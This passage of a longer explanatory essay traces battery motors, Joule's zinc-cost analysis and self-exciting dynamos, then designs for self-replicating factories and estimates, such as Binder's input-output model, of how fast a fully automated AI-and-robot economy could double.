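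The same newspaper put the running cost at a quarter of steam's, and the *New York Herald* at a tenth. Nicholas Callan, an Irish professor quoted in *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* (2023), also estimated a quarter, for a railway engine that would cost £250 to build and £300 a year to run. According to Invention & Technology's *The Blacksmith's Motor* (1994), when Davenport's neighbours objected that zinc was expensive, he replied that electric power would get cheaper with improvement, as steam had. His 528-fold gain did not address their objection, because it was a gain in power per pound of machine, not per pound of zinc.

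Moritz Jacobi, a Prussian who moved to St Petersburg, built much stronger motors. Doppelbauer's *The invention of the electric motor 1800-1854* puts their output at about 15 watts in May 1834, 300 watts in September 1838 and a kilowatt in August 1839, doubling about every ten months. The 1838 motor used 200 kilograms of batteries to drive a boat with 14 people along the river Neva at 2.5 kilometres an hour. Tsar Nicholas I gave Jacobi 12,000 dollars to show that the motor had practical uses, but Michalowicz's *Origin of the Electric Motor* (1948) remarks that the boat was little competition for rowers. Jacobi's next and last motor, in 1841, was only slightly better than the 1839 one.

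James Joule, then twenty and working in his family's brewery near Manchester, gave the most exact reason for expecting unlimited power. In a letter of May 1839, reprinted in *The Scientific Papers of James Prescott Joule* (1884), he reported that the pull between two electromagnets grows with the square of the current. Doubling the current would use zinc twice as fast but quadruple the pull, so a motor running at the same speed would need half as much zinc for the same work. Each further doubling would halve the cost again, and Joule concluded that it "may be reduced *ad infinitum*". He cautioned, however, that nobody yet knew how far the currents that magnets themselves produce might reduce the expected gains.

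### The voltage of a turning motor

Michael Faraday had discovered in 1831 that a coil moving near a magnet generates a voltage. A motor is a coil turning near a magnet, so it also generates a voltage, called back electromotive force, which opposes the battery. Joule credited Jacobi with showing that this voltage was the main obstacle to a better motor.

Suppose that a 10-volt battery drives a motor with permanent magnets, that the whole circuit has a resistance of 1 ohm, and that the motor generates 1 volt for every 100 turns a minute. The current equals the voltage left over, divided by the resistance:

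| Turns a minute | Opposing voltage | Current (amperes) | Power from battery (watts) | Mechanical power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 18.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 750 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1,000 turns a minute, the voltage generated by the motor cancels the battery's voltage and no current flows, so even a frictionless motor could not go faster. The mechanical power peaks at half that speed, where half of the battery's energy turns into heat in the wires.

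In 1840 Joule measured how the current fell as speed rose in an engine whose magnets were all electromagnets. It dropped from 24.6 units at rest to 15 at 10 feet a second. Raising the speed from rest to 2 feet a second added 3.8 units of output, but raising it from 8 to 10 added only 0.3. The law he drew from these figures implies that output would have peaked at about 15 feet a second, about 5 per cent above its level at 10.

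A stronger battery raises the limit. With 20 volts, the motor in the table could reach 2,000 turns a minute and a peak of 100 watts, four times as much as before. But the battery has twice as many cells and each passes twice the current, so it consumes zinc four times as fast. Joule found the same when he went from 40 pairs of plates to 80. At 8 feet a second, the output rose from 2.08 units to 8.85, but the work from each pound of zinc rose only from 65,000 foot-pounds to 66,950 (a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot). In his 1839 argument, Joule had counted the extra current but not the extra cells needed to drive it.

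### Zinc against coal

Joule's best result was 331,400 foot-pounds of work from a pound of zinc, using a more powerful type of battery invented by William Grove. He compared this with about 1,500,000 foot-pounds from a pound of coal in the best Cornish steam engine. In February 1841, less than two years after his hopeful letter, he told an audience in Manchester that he "almost" despaired of electromagnetism as an economical source of power. He said that even if the motor matched the steam engine pound for pound, zinc and battery fluids cost far too much.

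Joule's figure for coal was too high, since the best Cornish engine in regular work in 1840 produced only about a million foot-pounds per pound of coal. But the price of zinc matters more. *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* puts it at twenty times that of coal by weight, so on Joule's figures the zinc needed for a given amount of work cost about ninety times as much as the coal.

A better motor could not have closed that gap. A pound of zinc in a Grove battery, at about 1.9 volts, can deliver at most 1.9 million foot-pounds of electrical energy. Joule's engine already turned about 18 per cent of this into work, including the work it did against its own friction. A perfect motor would have done less than six times as much work, and its fuel would still have cost about sixteen times as much as coal. Doppelbauer cites an 1850 estimate by R. Hunt that electric power cost 25 times as much as steam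 under the best conditions.

Davenport's comparison with steam was misleading because battery motors had far less room for improvement than the early steam engines. The zinc that fueled the batteries also had to be smelted, and smelters burned several tons of coal to produce each ton of zinc. A battery motor therefore got its energy from coal, but indirectly and wastefully.

### A machine that strengthens its own magnet

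Faraday's discovery also offered a way to make electricity without consuming zinc, by using a steam engine to turn a coil near a magnet. The early generators, called magnetos, used permanent steel magnets, which were weak and tended to lose their magnetism. In 1866 Henry Wilde of Manchester used the current from a small magneto to power an electromagnet. His *Experimental Researches in Magnetism and Electricity* (1867) reports that four steel magnets that could together hold 40 pounds produced enough current for the electromagnet to hold 178.5 pounds. He concluded that an "indefinitely small" amount of magnetism could induce an "indefinitely large" amount. His measurements gave some reason to doubt this, because adding the second steel magnet raised the load the electromagnet could hold by 66.5 pounds, while adding the fourth raised it by only 28.

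The next step was to feed a generator's current back into its own magnet, and several people took it within months of one another. According to Jarvis (1955), in *The History of Electrical Engineering*, the American Moses Farmer described such a machine in a letter of November 1866, and Cornelius Varley and his son Samuel applied for a British patent in December. Werner Siemens's paper came before the Berlin Academy in January 1867, and on 14 February his brother Charles William and Charles Wheatstone both presented the idea to the Royal Society in London. Jarvis thinks Wilde's paper set them all thinking. The Dane Søren Hjorth had already patented a generator in 1855 that combined permanent magnets with electromagnets fed by its own current.

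The younger Siemens explains how a self-exciting generator works in *On the Conversion of Dynamical into Electrical Force* (1867). Soft iron keeps a trace of magnetism from earlier use, and it can also gain one by touching a permanent magnet or being aligned with the Earth's field. When an engine turns the coil in this weak field, a small current flows. The commutator sends the current through the fixed magnet's windings in the direction that strengthens the magnet. The stronger magnet produces more current, which strengthens the magnet again. The machine soon became known as the dynamo.

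At a steady speed, and while the magnetism is weak, the voltage is proportional to the current i, so write it as Gi. Driving the current through the resistance R of the wires uses up Ri. The rest makes the current grow, and the coil's inductance L, its opposition to any change in current, determines how quickly:

L di/dt = (G − R)i

The equation for the current has the same form as the one for machines that copy themselves, with G in place of the rate at which machines are built and R in place of the rate at which they wear out. When G exceeds R, the current grows exponentially at the rate (G − R)/L. If the engine turns too slowly, G is smaller than R and the trace of magnetism never builds up. With G = 2 volts per ampere, R = 1 ohm and L = 0.5 henries, the current doubles every 0.35 seconds.

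Saturation of the iron ends this growth. Iron consists of many tiny magnetic regions, and a current magnetises it by lining them up. Once most of them point the same way, more current adds little. Joule had met the effect in 1839, when he tripled the current in an electromagnet. By his square law its lift should have risen from 3.5 pounds to 31.5, but it reached only 21. To include saturation in the example, suppose that the voltage is 2i/(1 + i/10) instead of 2i. It then exactly balances the resistance at 10 amperes, and growth stops there:

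| Seconds | Current without saturation (amperes) | Current with saturation (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 30 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 220 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 1,630 | 9.2 |

The driving engine imposes a second limit. The dynamo produces its own magnetism but draws all its energy from the engine, and the coil gets harder to turn as the current rises. In a circuit of 1 ohm, the engine has to supply 100 watts to sustain a current of 10 amperes, and all of that power becomes heat. A person turning a handle at 25 watts could never sustain more than 5 amperes, however good the iron was. The 1,630 amperes in the last row would take more than 3,500 horsepower.

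Siemens described this limit in the same paper as the discovery. He wrote that the resistance to turning rises to a maximum that depends on the driving force and on how well the wires conduct. In practice, either the driving belt slipped or the wires got hot enough to set fire to their silk insulation. His brother Werner nevertheless told the Berlin Academy that technology could now generate current of "unlimited strength" (quoted in National MagLab's *Werner von Siemens*). This was wrong for any single machine but more reasonable for dynamos in general, because engineers could now build larger ones and drive them with stronger engines, without depending on steel magnets.

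Heat was the most troublesome limit at first. Jarvis reports that early dynamos could run for only about three hours, because the changing magnetism set up stray currents that heated their solid iron cores. The manager of a Birmingham electroplating works cooled the magnets with water, then fed the warmed water to a boiler. In 1870 Zénobe Gramme built a rotating core from iron wire coated in bitumen, which blocked most of the stray currents.

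### How electric motors replaced steam

Tests in the 1870s by Trinity House, which ran England's lighthouses, found that a Siemens dynamo weighed almost thirty times less than an earlier magneto and gave four times as much light per horsepower. Dynamos also made electric motors much cheaper to run. If a dynamo, its wires and a motor together waste half of a steam engine's work, electric power takes twice as much fuel, and so costs twice as much in fuel, as using the engine directly. Power from zinc batteries had cost about ninety times as much. For that modest extra fuel cost, a factory with dynamo power could put a small motor on each machine and do without its own steam engine and a building full of shafts and belts.

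The physicist W. E. Ayrton told an audience of working men in 1879 that electricity would one day replace steam and water, according to *Electricity as a Motive Power* in the Journal of the Telegraph. In American factories, electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of mechanical power in 1899 and more than half by 1919. When the *Herald* announced in 1837 that the days of steam were "gone forever", it was some eighty years early about factories and wrong about the source of the power, because most of the new power stations burned coal to raise steam. Joule's calculation was correct for batteries that consume zinc, but it did not apply to a motor powered by a dynamo.

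Invention & Technology suggests that heavy investment in the 1840s and 1850s might have produced steam-driven dynamos earlier. Davenport's second machine of 1837 makes this plausible because it had the basic layout of the 1867 dynamo, with electromagnets in both its fixed and moving parts, a commutator, and one current running through all the coils. Silliman noticed that it kept turning, with less energy, after he disconnected the fixed magnets from the battery, probably because their iron had kept some magnetism. By 1838 the physicist Heinrich Lenz had shown that a generator could run as a motor. Davenport's coils may have needed an impractical speed to build up a current, but nobody seems to have tried turning such a machine with a steam engine.

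## Designs for self-replicating factories since 1948

A dynamo can strengthen its own magnetic field, but it cannot make another dynamo. Butler had argued that machines might reproduce as a group, but he did not explain how they would store and pass on their design. The mathematician John von Neumann explained how in lectures starting in 1948, and engineers have since proposed factories based on his ideas.

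### Von Neumann's stored description

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a common objection to the idea that a machine could copy itself. The machine would need a description of itself, and if that description is part of the machine, it seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a stockroom full of spare parts. It has a tape that stores information, and three working units:

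1. A constructor reads a description from the tape and builds whatever it describes.
2. A copier duplicates a tape without acting on its contents.
3. A controller runs the other two in the right order.

The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. The controller first has the constructor build a new set of all three. It then has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. The new machine is complete, and no endless series of descriptions is needed, because the copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it.

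The scheme also allows improvement. If somebody adds the description of a lathe to the tape, the machine builds a lathe along with a copy of itself. If the copier makes a mistake, every later generation inherits it, so natural selection can act on these mistakes. Von Neumann thought that machines below some threshold of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

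Living cells use the same arrangement. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and copies the DNA separately when it divides. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 book *What is Life?* had treated chromosomes as both plan and builder. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, credits von Neumann with showing that the two are separate, and calls this "not trivial".

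Von Neumann therefore showed that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction, but he left the engineering almost untouched. His stockroom already contains the finished parts, and in his more rigorous version, a mathematical grid of cells, new parts appear out of nothing. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, points out that the grid model has no energy, force or conservation of matter. Such a model cannot show how long a real machine would take to copy itself, or where its motors would come from.

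### Moore's artificial plants

In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed a machine that would sit on the seashore and take all its materials from nature rather than from a stockroom. It would extract magnesium and other elements from sea water, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and silicon from the sand. Sunlight would power it through a solar battery or a steam engine. It would make its own wires, gears, pipes and tanks, then assemble them into another machine. People could harvest the machines for their magnesium, much as they harvest cotton.

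Moore admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler, but its output would stay constant while his plants' output grew exponentially. With a doubling time of one year, a single plant would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years. He made doubling time the main test of a design. A doubling time of six months or a year would be a great success, but machines that doubled no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment.

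Sunlight limits how fast a solar-powered machine can copy itself, because the energy needed to build the machine grows with its mass, while the sunlight it receives grows only with its area. A machine twice as long, wide and high has eight times the mass but catches four times the light, so it takes twice as long to gather the energy for a copy. Moore noted that algae on a pond can double in less than a week, whereas a sequoia may need centuries.

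If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and the machine turns a tenth of it into useful power, each square metre collects about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 35 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of finished parts, that is enough to make 5 kilograms. A machine weighing 5 kilograms per square metre could therefore collect the energy needed to make its own weight in parts in a year. One weighing 50 kilograms per square metre would need ten years.

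Moore expected chemistry to be the hardest problem and thought it might need advances beyond the technology of 1956. He did not list the materials, give a weight or design any of the processes, so his one-year doubling time was a target.

### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA summer study in 1980 attempted the missing calculations for a factory on the Moon. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), which reports the results, describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would land, unpack itself and spread into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground and dig up soil. Chemical plants would separate the soil into useful materials, other machines would turn these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

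The team chose the 100 tonnes and a replication time of one working year as trial values, then estimated what machinery would be needed to meet them:

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Machinery for making parts | 0.14 to 20.4 |
| Assembly robots | 0.08 to 1.15 |
| Repair robots, computer, storage, transport and navigation | 9.2 |
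| Total | 63 to 146 |

The estimates of total mass range from below 100 tonnes to above it, which the team took as tentative evidence that the idea was feasible. But replication depends on making parts, and the high estimate for the parts-making equipment is about 150 times the low one. The lower total also omits the three tonnes that the team allowed for electronics manufacture. A single machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, although chips with larger features need far lighter equipment.

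The study's best-known forecast is that output could reach a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years". These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the study's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night. If every factory builds its own copy, output after ten working years is only 51,200 tonnes a year.

The higher figure requires all the factories to cooperate. Two of them finish the next one in half a year, three in a third of a year, and N of them in 1/N of a year. The time to reach N factories is then

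T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which makes the number grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. By the tenth year there are 12,367 factories, and they must complete another 100-tonne factory roughly every 43 minutes of working time. That might be possible if the finished sections of many incomplete factories went straight to work, but the study did not show how to organise it.

### What closure requires

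The study set out three basic requirements for closure:

- Matter closure: the factory can handle materials in every way needed to build its copy.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to do so.
- Information closure: it can direct all the work without outside control.

The study also used the term "parts closure" for a factory's ability to make every component in its own machines. The factory must still make enough of each component, and make them fast enough to meet its replication time.

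Matter closure requires much more soil as it nears 100 per cent. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A factory using only 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms to supply them all, so a 100-tonne copy would take 4,500 tonnes. If it used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry, a copy of that size would take about 300,000 tonnes. Yet both designs could get more than 90 per cent of their material, by mass, from 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of product. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise concludes that designers should favour simple machines made from common minerals.

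Parts have a similar problem, because a machine that fills one gap may contain parts the factory cannot make either. Suppose a factory lacks the means to make 100 of its parts, and the equipment for making each missing part adds m new parts on average. The total number to provide for is

100(1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = 100/(1 − m)

as long as m is less than 1. With m = 0.9 the list ends at 1,000 parts, and with m = 0.99 at 10,000. If m is 1 or more, it never ends. The study argued that the list must be finite, since all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. That is correct, but a finite list could still be as long as the parts list of the whole world economy. The team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

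It therefore suggested importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth. Earlier studies of space factories that would not copy themselves had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The rest consisted of "vitamin parts", light but hard-to-make items such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### A factory that makes 95 per cent of itself

Take a 100-tonne factory that can copy itself in a year but has to import 5 tonnes of vitamin parts for each copy. Write M for its mass, c for its closure by mass and S for the tonnes of imports available each year. The number of new factories in a year cannot exceed

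S / ((1 − c)M)

If Earth sends 500 tonnes a year, the limit is 100 new factories. Closure of 99 per cent raises the limit to 500, and full closure removes it. Starting with one factory and ignoring wear:

| Year | 95% closure | 99% closure | 100% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 428 | 1,012 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 928 | 3,512 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1,428 | 6,012 | 1,048,576 |

For the first seven years, the need for imports does not slow growth. After that, the factory with 95 per cent closure stops growing exponentially and adds 100 copies a year. Raising closure to 99 per cent permits only about two more doublings before growth becomes linear. To keep doubling in year 20, the 95 per cent factory would need 2.6 million tonnes of imports that year.

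The percentage is also a poor measure of difficulty, because closure by mass can be nearly complete even when the missing parts are the hardest to make.

### The RepRap printer

The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 and accepted low closure from the outset. RepRap's 3D printer lays down melted plastic in layers and can print the brackets, corner joints and other plastic parts of another printer. The owner has to buy the plastic, motors, electronics, heated nozzle, steel rods, bearings, belts and screws, and assemble the machine. The early models printed about half of their own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts.

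The first copy was running in 2008, and the project estimated that people had built about 4,500 machines within roughly two and a half years. The imported half of each machine did not limit this growth, because it consisted of cheap, ordinary goods that factories already made in far greater numbers than a few thousand hobbyists could use.

RepRap printers did not multiply enough to use up the world's supply of motors, because once many people wanted 3D printers, specialised factories could make most of the parts faster than other printers could. A printer can take an hour to make a bracket that an injection mould produces in under a minute. On Earth, machines that each do one job well usually outcompete a machine that copies itself.

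### Lunar industry by generations

The Moon has no such competitors. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed starting there with machines too simple to copy themselves and improving them over six generations. In *Import AI 480* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the cost of launching the proposed equipment on SpaceX's Starship at 1.5 to 4.2 billion dollars.

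The first set of lunar machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, needs 64 kilowatts and includes eight 3D printers that together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. This set would use crude alloys to build a second generation that is less efficient and two and a half times as heavy. The plan starts with the equivalent of machinery from the 1700s and aims to reach present-day technology within a few decades. The designs would come from Earth, whereas Maudslay and his successors had to discover how to make each better tool.

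In the model, Earth supplies 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, depending on how fast the industry grows. The third generation makes 90 per cent of its own electronics, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of imports grows exponentially along with the industry, as in the 95 per cent factory above.

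Metzger and colleagues set these percentages as targets and put them into the model. They assume that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The model therefore shows how quickly a lunar industry could grow if it achieved closure, but not whether it could achieve it. The industry would also have little information closure in its early generations, because people on Earth would operate the robots by remote control.

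Printing speed is a more immediate constraint. The model assumes that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, but commercial machines produced only 0.10 to 0.15 when the team wrote. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates that at 0.1 kilograms an hour, the first set's yearly output would fall from 24.5 tonnes to 4.9, and each kilogram would take 80 kilowatt-hours instead of 16. Metzger and colleagues found that such slow printers could lengthen a generation to ten years. They suggested printing moulds and casting most of the parts, a return to Etzler's method of 1833. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes another lunar design in which casting is preferred because castings can be used to make new moulds, whereas a factory that relied on lasers would have to make lasers.

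Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's Elon Musk wants robots to help build factories on the Moon for AI satellites. According to eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026), the company could take aluminium, titanium and silicon from the lunar soil but would ship chips and other components from Earth. Growth would then depend on those shipments, however many robots SpaceX had.

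### What engineers have built

The NASA study's section on *Feasibility* proposed a test programme in four phases. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same. Phase B adds other useful products. In Phase C the robot gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D only soil and ore.

Working replicators have stayed close to Phase A. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made small hooked blocks that could link together. When he shook a tray of loose blocks containing one linked pair, the pair caused others to link in the same pattern. Researchers later built LEGO robots that could assemble copies of themselves from a few ready-made modules. In 2005 a team at Cornell University demonstrated a stack of four motorised cubes that built another stack in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes within its reach, with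 the motors and electronics already inside.

Replicating a machine from ready-made modules is less impressive when more of the work has gone into the modules. Freitas and Merkle recall a remark from the NASA study that replication would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another robot. RepRap's task is harder because it shapes many of its parts from plain plastic, but people still have to assemble them.

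No machine has reached Phase D. *The Next Evolution* calls a physical replicator with full material closure "a distant dream", and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) finds that no existing system can replicate or repair itself in space without supplies from Earth. To copy itself from soil, a machine would have to combine mining, chemical refining, precision machining, chip-making and assembly at a scale small enough to copy.

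Part of the explanation is that few people have tried. A conference in 1998 offered $1,000 for the most original self-replicating machine demonstrated on site, and Freitas and Merkle report that nobody entered. The prize would hardly have covered the cost of the motors, so the lack of entries is weak evidence of how hard such machines are to build. On Earth, anyone who needs a bearing can buy one, so there is seldom a reason to build a factory that makes its own.

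### Cells and economies

Living cells show that reproduction from raw material is physically possible. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can make all its own proteins, membranes and DNA in a solution of sugar and simple salts, where it doubles in about an hour. In a rich broth that supplies many of its building blocks, it can double in 20 minutes, so higher closure means slower growth even for a bacterium.

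Cells have advantages that a factory of motors and gears lacks. They build every protein from about twenty kinds of amino acid, using one general-purpose machine, the ribosome. The protein chains mostly fold by themselves and drift to where the cell needs them, so there is little assembly to do. Bacteria are proof that a machine can copy itself from simple materials but, given these advantages, not that a steel and silicon factory could do it in a year.

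The world economy is closer to what the designers have in mind. It makes all its own lathes, bearings, chips and chip-making machines, and its only input from space is sunlight. The NASA study counted it as a clear case of parts closure, provided that the system includes people.

This answers the doubt that any set of industrial machines could be closed, but the set is enormous. Human-made objects weigh roughly a trillion tonnes, ten billion times as much as NASA's seed. Most of that is buildings and roads, and much of the rest is duplicates, so a far smaller set might do. The economy also relies on several billion people, whom its factories cannot make, to operate, repair and redesign its machines.

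## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

If AI and robots could do the work of the people who now run the world's machines, growth would no longer depend on the size of the workforce. In the earlier model of machines and labour, removing the workers let output double every 4.6 years, but its numbers were invented. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate a realistic figure from industrial statistics and physics. Nobody has observed an economy without workers, so their results are calculations of what might be possible.

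### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave an early estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and move more slowly. A company that has trained a capable AI system can soon run millions of copies of it, but a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to build millions of robots.

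*The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice on each task. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that office workers displaced by AI could double the manual workforce. Together these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. A commenter on the copy posted to the LessWrong forum doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on an atomic scale and multiply faster because small objects take less time to make.

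Davidson and Hadshar begin their estimate of how fast robots could multiply at first with American manufacturing. In 2022 it added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If manufacturers had made only buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to duplicate what they had. Running factories day and night and managing them better might cut this to a year or less.

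Davidson and Hadshar's other calculation starts from one humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the usual pace does six times as much work in a year, worth 240,000 dollars, so if it costs 100,000 dollars it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes an existing factory whose cost is spread over ten years. For the number of robots to double every five months, they would have to build new factories within weeks and recover the cost almost at once. Davidson and Hadshar think the need to build factories would lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and that doing without human engineers and managers could shorten it to about one year.

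Both methods give a doubling time of roughly a year, though the same appendix also gives it as "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but their makers, like the builders of RepRap printers, could buy parts and power from a much larger economy.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to come faster, because industries usually cut their costs as they produce more. For the economy as a whole, they assume that costs halve with every three doublings of production. Robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast, so e would be 1/3 in the earlier equation for improvement. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years, and the curve becomes infinite within five years.

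Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the minimum time real robots would need to build one another. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double theirs. Another LessWrong commenter correctly objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible replicator. But the comparison can also overstate how fast robots could multiply, because fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made and don't have to build machine tools such as lathes.

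### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a much more detailed calculation in a series of posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation is based on input-output tables, which he explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. These tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of per cent. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

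Binder uses these tables to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann developed the theory before he worked on self-copying machines.

In a simple model, an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. In a mill, one machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a shop, one machine builds one new machine a year from 5 tonnes of steel. A new machine therefore takes one machine-year in the shop and half a machine-year in the mill, or 1.5 in all. If the machines are used only to make more machines, their number grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or 0.667 a year. If a tenth of them wear out each year, the net rate is 0.567 and the stock doubles every 1.2 years.

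The economy grows that fast only if a third of the machines are in mills and two thirds are in shops. If nine tenths were in mills, the shops could build only enough machines to replace those that wore out, and unused steel would pile up.

For hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the worn-out equipment it replaces, and B the equipment it must hold. An economy growing at the rate g must also add gBx of new equipment each year. The Von Neumann growth rate is the g that satisfies the equation with a positive output in every industry that growth needs. The solution for x gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

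Binder used American data for 398 industries in 2017. With free labour and factories working their present hours, he got a rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. Coarser data for 18 rich countries, including the United States, gave doubling times of one to two years, apart from Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considered unreliable. He then added several costs in turn:

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
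|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Plus costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Plus construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

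Each cell gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could work at night but their equipment would still need time to cool down and be repaired.

### What each cost does to the rate

Binder expects robots and computing to slow growth only a little, because they would be cheap. A robot that cost 30,000 dollars and did work worth 30 dollars an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, he relies on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and the plausible values differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. If the central value is right, one server could replace about 130 office workers. It would cost 425,000 dollars, including its share of a data centre, and pay for itself in under three weeks.

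If both cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock rate would fall by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, according to Binder's own figures. Yet he later wrote that a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly.

Rapid growth would also force miners to work poorer deposits with more equipment. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77, because these mines are a small part of the economy. The same tenfold increase for oil and gas would lower it to 0.41.

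The main table may understate this problem. Its third row assumes that mining needs twice as much equipment as it does now, and Binder intends this assumption to cover a switch to renewable power as well. When he modelled the switch directly using prices expected for 2030, the growth rate was 0.45 with solar power and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, well below the table's 0.70. A fast-growing economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore double about every year and a half, even before accounting for construction delays.

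Delays slow growth because capital tied up in a half-built factory cannot help build anything else. At 0.79 a year, the economy would grow almost fivefold during a two-year wait. Builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last, so the average wait is about half the construction time. The table uses average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average wait for buildings were two years, the growth rate would drop to 0.49 even if equipment arrived immediately.

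The last row allows for people who want to consume some of the output. Economists often describe this choice with the formula

g = (λ − ρ)/η

where λ is the Von Neumann growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is small and η is 2, people reinvest half their output and the economy grows at half its maximum rate. But if η is 1, the formula has them reinvest nearly everything, which is hard to believe. Studies put η between about 1 and 2, so the row is only an illustration. Binder also gives a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

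### Getting there from today's economy

An economy reaches the Von Neumann rate only with the right mix of industries, and America's present mix is far from it. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* calculates the quickest way to make this shift without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

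Machinery and metal production could double within months, because America now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities would grow more slowly, because power stations need a lot of equipment and already supply a large economy. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If factories work round the clock, utilities take 2.4 years to double without construction delays and about four years with realistic delays. The second doubling is faster, because by then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries.

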